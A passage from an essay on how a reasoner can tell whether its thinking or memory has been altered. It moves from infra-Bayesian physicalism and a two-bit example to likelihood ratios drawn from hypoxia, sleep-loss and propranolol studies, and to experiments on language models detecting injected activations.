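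Kosoy and Appel use the transform to define when a memory is real. An agent's memory of a series of events is real if the world ran the agent's program at every earlier stage of that series. They don't hold the agent responsible for copies of itself that have fake memories, because learning can't be guaranteed unless an agent can trust its memory. They also assume the agent can trust its computer.

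Roughly speaking, the theory requires its agents to regard a world that runs more computations as at least as good as one that runs fewer. They must therefore always rank the destruction of the universe as the worst possible outcome, although people can easily imagine worse ones. Kosoy calls this the strongest objection to the theory and says that every solution she knows requires accepting something strange. A year after the original post, she had found no new problems but had made little progress on the open ones. The original post doesn't prove that these agents learn faster than agents with ordinary bridge hypotheses.

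### A reasoner with two bits

A small example shows how the models differ. Suppose a reasoner has two bits of memory and a program stored elsewhere. Each evening, a lamp is on with probability 0.9. The reasoner records 1 in its first bit if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off. Its program then calculates a reply from that bit and stores the reply in the second. Overnight, the world flips the first bit with probability 0.1, whether or not the lamp was on. In the morning, the first bit is 0.

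In the standard model, the first bit is part of the history, so the reasoner concludes that the lamp was off. It has no hypothesis about a flip, so it cannot assign a probability to one.

**Rewritable code.** Suppose the first bit is also part of the program and determines what the reasoner does in the morning. In the evening, the reasoner can predict that the bit has a 0.1 chance of flipping. If the wrong action would lose it 50 units of utility, it should give up as many as 5 units for a shield that prevents the flip. If the bit does flip, the altered program makes the choice in the morning, and the model includes no test for whether a flip has happened.

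**Rewritable memory.** Whether the reasoner can detect a flip depends on its program. If the program always replies by copying the first bit into the second, a flip leaves the bits as 0 and 1. The program would never have replied 1 to a 0, so the reasoner can prove that the flip happened. If the second bit is 0, it can prove that no flip happened. But if the program always replies 0, the second bit is 0 either way, so the reasoner can't tell whether a flip happened.

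The reasoner can then only compare the two explanations. The probability that the lamp was on and the bit flipped is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The probability that the lamp was off and the bit didn't flip is 0.1 × 0.9, also 0.09, so the reasoner's credence in a flip should be 0.5. If the first bit had read 1, its credence in a flip would be 0.01/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.01. The earlier lesson that surprising beliefs deserve more suspicion therefore applies to memories too.

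**Bridge hypotheses.** For the program that always replies 0, the reasoner's credence in a flip is again 0.5, but it can now also use its knowledge of physics. Suppose particles cause the flips, and a detector picked up so few that night that the chance of a flip was only 0.001. Before normalization, the probability is then 0.0009 for the explanation with a flip and 0.0999 for the one without, so the reasoner's credence in a flip falls to about 0.01.

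Permanent changes are harder to classify. If someone reverses the wire to the first bit, that bit will read 0 on most mornings. The reasoner may learn a new bridge, in which 0 means the lamp was on. This helps it predict the lamp, but the new bridge doesn't mark the reversed wire as a fault.

**Infra-Bayesian physicalism.** Suppose the lamp was on. The second bit then stores the program's reply to "on". A different reply to "on" would contradict that bit, so the world ran the program on "on". A different reply to "off" would contradict nothing physical, so the world need not have run the program on "off". The morning memory of "off" is therefore fake unless the world ran that computation somewhere else. If the lamp was off and no flip happened, the same test shows that the memory is real.

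This test works even if the program always replies 0, provided the agent treats those replies as unknown. But it can separate real memories from fake ones only after a physical hypothesis has specified what the lamp did, so the reasoner can't use it to learn which hypothesis is true. When the reasoner chooses its morning action, it is responsible only for worlds in which its memory is real, so it acts as if no flip had happened. A fake memory could also pass the test if another copy of the reasoner had seen the lamp off, because the definition covers anything the world ran, not just what this particular machine ran.

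### How the models meet the four demands

The previous section asked a bridge principle to do four things, and the models do so to different degrees:

| | Picks out the process's outputs | Separates a fault from a different function | Separates corrupting from informing influences | Works without assuming reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | Assumed | No | No | No |
| Rewritable code | Assumed | Only if every change counts as a fault | Assumed, since code and observations arrive separately | No |
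| Rewritable memory | Assumed | No, since it assumes the original program | Partly, by exposing some forged records | Partly, since it can test its memory but not its code |
| Bridge hypotheses | Yes, if the agent learns the right bridge | No | Partly, by estimating how often each influence misleads | No |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Yes, given a physical hypothesis | Partly, by taking the agent's source code as the standard | Partly, by separating real from fake memories | No |

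Infra-Bayesian physicalism does the most to meet the first demand because it supplies a test, which logical induction lacks, of whether the physical world is running a given program. The memory model comes closest to meeting the fourth, because the program that copies its first bit can detect a flip without relying on that bit to be correct. This comparison works only if the program is intact. Orseau and Ring point out that if the environment could also rewrite the code, the agent could no longer check its past actions this way, since its earlier self might have been running a different program.

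## Experiments on whether altered reasoners notice

The reasoner with two bits knew that flips happened one night in ten. Someone who wonders whether something has altered her thinking rarely has such a figure, yet to use the discount formula she needs s, the probability that her belief is sound. Often her only evidence is that her thinking seems fine to her. How much this should reassure her depends on how often altered people also feel fine, which experimenters can measure by altering people's thinking and asking them whether it seems fine.

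Bayes' theorem shows which figures matter. Once she notices that she feels normal, her odds of being sound are her earlier odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

L = P(feels normal | sound) / P(feels normal | altered).

L is the share of sound people who feel normal divided by the share of altered people who do. If the two shares are equal, L is 1 and feeling normal is no evidence that a person is sound. The first share can't exceed 1, so L can't be greater than 1 divided by the second. If half of altered people feel normal, L is at most 2, even if all sound people feel normal.

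### Low oxygen

Hanakova, Socha and colleagues (2026), in *Hypoxia awareness and symptom dynamics under aviation-related simulated exposure*, tested 23 healthy young adults, 17 of them active pilots and none formally trained to recognise hypoxia. Each breathed through a mask in two 15-minute sessions, without knowing which one involved low oxygen. The mask supplied ordinary air in the first session and, in the second, a mixture with 9 per cent oxygen, equivalent to an altitude of about 6,200 metres. The participants named the colours of printed words and compared rotated shapes, and had to report as soon as they thought they were hypoxic.

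Of the 23 people, 13 reported hypoxia on low oxygen and 5 reported it on ordinary air. If we count everyone else as feeling normal, 18 felt normal on ordinary air and 10 felt normal on low oxygen, so L is 18/10, or 1.8.

The pilot who noticed her altitude might think she is as likely to be short of oxygen as not. If we count her reasoning as altered whenever she is short of oxygen, feeling normal raises her odds of being sound from 1:1 to 1.8:1, a credence of 0.64. If she had started at 0.9, she would end at 0.94. If she feels hypoxic, the likelihood ratio is 13/5 in favour of hypoxia, and her credence that she is sound falls from 0.5 to 0.28.

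These figures are rough because there were so few participants. L would have been about 2.6 (18/7) if three more had noticed the low oxygen, and about 1.4 (18/13) if three fewer had. Everyone also breathed the ordinary air first, so some may have reported hypoxia in the second session because they were paying closer attention to themselves. They all knew, too, that hypoxia was possible. A pilot who isn't expecting it may be less likely to notice it, in which case feeling normal should reassure her even less.

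Some feelings seem to be better signs of low oxygen than others. On a questionnaire after each session, 19 people reported some confusion or disorientation on low oxygen, but so did 17 on ordinary air, so feeling confused was hardly evidence of low oxygen. Shortness of breath rose from 3 people on ordinary air to 9 on low oxygen, and nausea rose from none to 7. None of these differences was statistically significant after Hanakova and colleagues corrected for testing 15 symptoms, so they are at most a hint that the pilot should pay attention to her breathing rather than to whether her head feels clear. The participants' ratings of their breathing, taken every two minutes, did worsen significantly over the low-oxygen session.

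Training seems to help. Hanakova and colleagues cite military studies in which more than 90 per cent of pilots recognised hypoxia after training. If trained pilots raised false alarms as often as these participants did, L would be about 0.78/0.10, or 7.8, and feeling normal would raise a pilot's probability of not being hypoxic from 0.5 to 0.89. But the ability fades, and NATO requires a refresher at least every five years.

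The review *Hypoxic Hypoxia and Brain Function in Military Aviation* describes a study that measured what people did rather than what they reported. More than 20 per cent of the participants failed to carry out emergency procedures when they were hypoxic, and 17 per cent carried them out when they were not hypoxic. These figures give the judgment that there is no emergency an L of at most about 0.83/0.20, or 4. The review also notes that hypoxia can cause euphoria and a strong sense of wellbeing, so a pilot who feels unusually well at high altitude has some reason to suspect hypoxia.

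The participants in the Prague experiment who noticed their hypoxia may have been reasoning as well as usual. Low oxygen had no measurable effect on the accuracy of participants' answers in either task, although they rated their concentration lower. A participant who noticed the low oxygen and cut her confidence in her answers to 0.5 would have discounted answers that were about as good as before. Practice may have hidden a small decline, since the low-oxygen session always came second, and the experiment was too small to rule one out. The experiment measured how well people detect a shortage of oxygen, which affects s in the mixture formula. Detecting mistakes is a different ability, and it affects the credence a participant should have if she is altered.

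### An instrument on the finger

All 23 participants also wore a fingertip oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen. Average readings fell for all of them, including the 10 who noticed nothing, and the typical drop was about 18 percentage points. This was much larger than the device's error, which the manufacturer gives as 2 points either way for readings between 70 and 100 per cent.

Hanakova and colleagues used the device to confirm the hypoxia and keep people safe, and didn't report how often a single reading would misclassify someone. Suppose, cautiously, that a reading gives the right verdict 95 per cent of the time in both conditions. A normal reading then has an L of 0.95/0.05, or 19. The pilot's credence that she is sound depends on what she started with and what she finds out:

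| Starting credence | She feels hypoxic | She feels normal | The oximeter reads normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.5 that she is sound, feels normal and gets a low reading. If the two signs err independently, her odds of being sound are 1.8 × 1/19, which is a credence of about 0.09, so she should believe the instrument over her feeling of being normal.

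Five independent reports of feeling normal would be as strong evidence as one normal oximeter reading, since 1.8 to the fifth power is about 19. But she can't get independent reports by asking herself five times, because low oxygen, which doesn't impair the oximeter, would probably mislead her in the same way each time.

The difference is larger when the pilot has to act. With the tailor's stakes (a gain of 10 from a sound decision and a loss of 100 from an altered one), acting is worthwhile only if the chance of alteration is below 1/11. A pilot who starts at even odds and feels normal still has a 0.36 chance of being altered, so she shouldn't act, and she shouldn't act if she feels hypoxic either. Consulting her feelings is therefore worth nothing here, because it wouldn't change her decision. After a normal oximeter reading, the chance of alteration is 0.05, and acting has an expected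 value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5. She expects a normal reading half the time, so the oximeter is worth 2.25 to her on average.

An oximeter measures only blood oxygen, so a short test of mental performance would be a more direct check on reasoning. However, such tests often miss the effects of mild hypoxia. *Sensitivity of cognitive function tests to acute hypoxia in healthy subjects*, a systematic review, reports how often tests showed a significant impairment in people breathing low oxygen at normal air pressure. At a blood oxygen level of 90 per cent or more, 4 per cent of the tests showed one. The share rose to 27 per cent at levels from 80 to 89, and to 55 per cent from 70 to 79. In experiments that lowered the air pressure instead, all nine tests at levels from 60 to 69 showed an impairment. These figures come from comparisons of groups, and a test on one person would usually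 be less sensitive. A test that shows no impairment may also be correct, because mild hypoxia may leave thinking intact.

### Short nights

The effects of sleep loss can be easy to notice at first. In *Mild to moderate partial sleep deprivation is associated with increased impulsivity*, young adults did worse on an attention test after sleeping too little. They correctly reported that they had done worse, and said they had tried harder.

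After many short nights, further sleep loss makes people feel only slightly sleepier. *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes* reports a study of healthy young men whose sleep was restricted for a week. Their average sleepiness rating (higher means sleepier) was 3.22 at the start, 3.82 after one short night, 4.66 after four and 4.73 after seven. *Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness* describes a similar pattern in earlier experiments. When people spent five hours in bed each night, they felt much sleepier after the first night but only modestly sleepier over the next six. Two weeks of four or six hours in bed gave similar results.

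Performance doesn't level off in the same way. According to *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance*, attention and other mental abilities keep deteriorating as short nights accumulate. So the longer the alteration has lasted, the weaker feeling normal is as evidence of being unimpaired. After one bad night, a person who feels as alert as usual has some reason to think that she is. After ten, she would probably say she felt no worse than last week even if she were performing much worse.

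This is an experimental parallel to the case of the woman whose standards loosened a little each day. Someone who compares herself with last week no longer has the baseline she needs. But she can still count the hours she has slept, and getting used to being tired doesn't affect that count.

### A drug that improved self-assessment

Some alterations may make people better judges of themselves. In *Noradrenaline blockade specifically enhances metacognitive performance* (2017), Hauser, Allen and colleagues gave volunteers either a placebo or 40 milligrams of propranolol, which blocks some effects of the brain chemical noradrenaline. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had taken which. The volunteers judged patterns of moving dots, and the task became harder or easier depending on how well each person did.

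Hauser and colleagues measured self-assessment by how well people's confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. Propranolol made people better at telling when their judgments about the dots were right, without affecting the judgments themselves.

Propranolol therefore resembles the forecaster's calibration drug, and is a counterexample to the idea that a reasoner should always trust her self-assessment less after an alteration. But this is one experiment with one simple visual task, and the benefit may not extend to fuel calculations. Someone who had taken the drug would also need another person to score her answers to tell whether it had worked for her.

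### Altering a language model

Researchers can alter a language model more precisely than they can alter a person. A model processes text by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, which researchers can change directly. In the experiment that Agolli cites, from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) isolated the pattern of activations for a word such as "dust", added it to the activations of one of Anthropic's Claude models while the model was working, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

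The success rate of about 20 per cent belongs to Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, and counts only trials in which the model also named the right word. The publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. A "yes" was therefore strong evidence of an alteration, but a "no" was worth very little. If 80 per cent of altered runs pass as normal, L is 1/0.8, or 1.25, which raises a credence of 0.5 only to 0.56. (L would be somewhat higher if we also counted runs in which the model noticed something but named the wrong word.)

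Other alterations are much easier for models to detect. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations of eight models by adding random noise or by dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero. They kept the disturbance weak enough for the models to answer simple questions about the text. When there was no disturbance, each model reported one at most 12.6 per cent of the time. At the highest strength, most models reported the noise at least 95.9 per cent of the time and the dropout at least 66 per cent of the time. For those models, L is at least 0.874/0.041, or about 21, for noise and at least 0.874/0.34, or about 2.6, for dropout.

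At the other extreme, Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, made over 78,000 measurements on eight smaller models and found that their reports were no better than guesses, so L was about 1. Like the oximeter, a simple classifier trained on the activations succeeded where self-reports failed. It told altered runs from normal ones with 95.8 per cent accuracy in one model and 75 per cent in another.

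*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that part of this variation comes from where the alteration enters the network. The researchers altered a model's processing of one sentence out of nine and asked the model which one it was. Early in training, the model's accuracy was at chance, 11.1 per cent, while a classifier's was 98.3 per cent. The fully pretrained model scored 89.6 per cent if the alteration entered at the first layer, but 37.7 per cent if it entered six layers later.

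Preparation can make models better at noticing alterations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa in which training raised detection to as much as 95.5 per cent without false alarms. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues gave a model a document arguing that AI systems can introspect. Its sensitivity to injected concepts rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

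Researchers disagree about whether a model that says yes when asked about an injection has detected it. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that an injection also made a small Llama model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, and that this shift explained all of its apparent detection. Lindsey found no such shift in Opus 4.1. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), injections made models less likely to say yes to control questions, so a general bias toward yes can't explain every result. The models in that study often noticed an injection but named the wrong concept.

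In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that models may be detecting only that something is odd. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in its instructions that it was obsessed with some topic. Models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often called this an injection, and they couldn't reliably tell instructions from injections when offered both answers. If ordinary text can lead a model to report an injection, such reports don't separate corrupting influences from informative ones, which a bridge principle should do.

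An alteration may also change a model's behaviour without the model reporting anything unusual. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected "pain state" changed a model's behaviour, and the model could be trained to name the state without error. Without that training, its reports hardly differed from those in matched control runs, with one exception, an excess of 2.2 percentage points.

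### One person's ratio

The pilot wants to know what feeling normal is worth in her own case, and an average may not tell her. The 23 participants in the low-oxygen experiment divide up as follows:

| | Reported hypoxia on low oxygen | Felt normal on low oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Reported hypoxia on ordinary air | 4 | 1 |
| Felt normal on ordinary air | 9 | 9 |

If each participant responded the same way every time, feeling normal would be conclusive evidence of enough oxygen for the nine who reported hypoxia only when they had it, and no evidence for the nine who never reported it. The average ratio of 1.8 would be wrong for both groups, but a pilot who didn't know which group she was in could do no better than use it. Each participant had only two sessions, so we can't tell how much of the difference between them was stable and how much was chance.

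Repeated chamber sessions could let the pilot estimate her own ratio. Hanakova and colleagues cite evidence that pilots tend to have similar symptoms each time they are hypoxic, so she could learn which feelings to look for. But that ratio would hold only for low oxygen. In the language-model results, the ratio ranges from about 1 to more than 20, depending on the model and the kind of alteration, and someone who suspects she has been given a drug she had never taken before doesn't know where in such a range her own ratio falls.

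All of these ratios also depend on someone knowing the truth independently. Hanakova and colleagues knew which gas was in the mask and which colour each word was printed in, and Rubin and colleagues knew which sentence they had altered. Nobody has independent knowledge of whether a week of philosophy improved a person's opinions or a psychedelic distorted them. To measure L for changes like these, an experimenter would first have to decide which people were reasoning well, and could use their track records to decide only where someone can check the answers.
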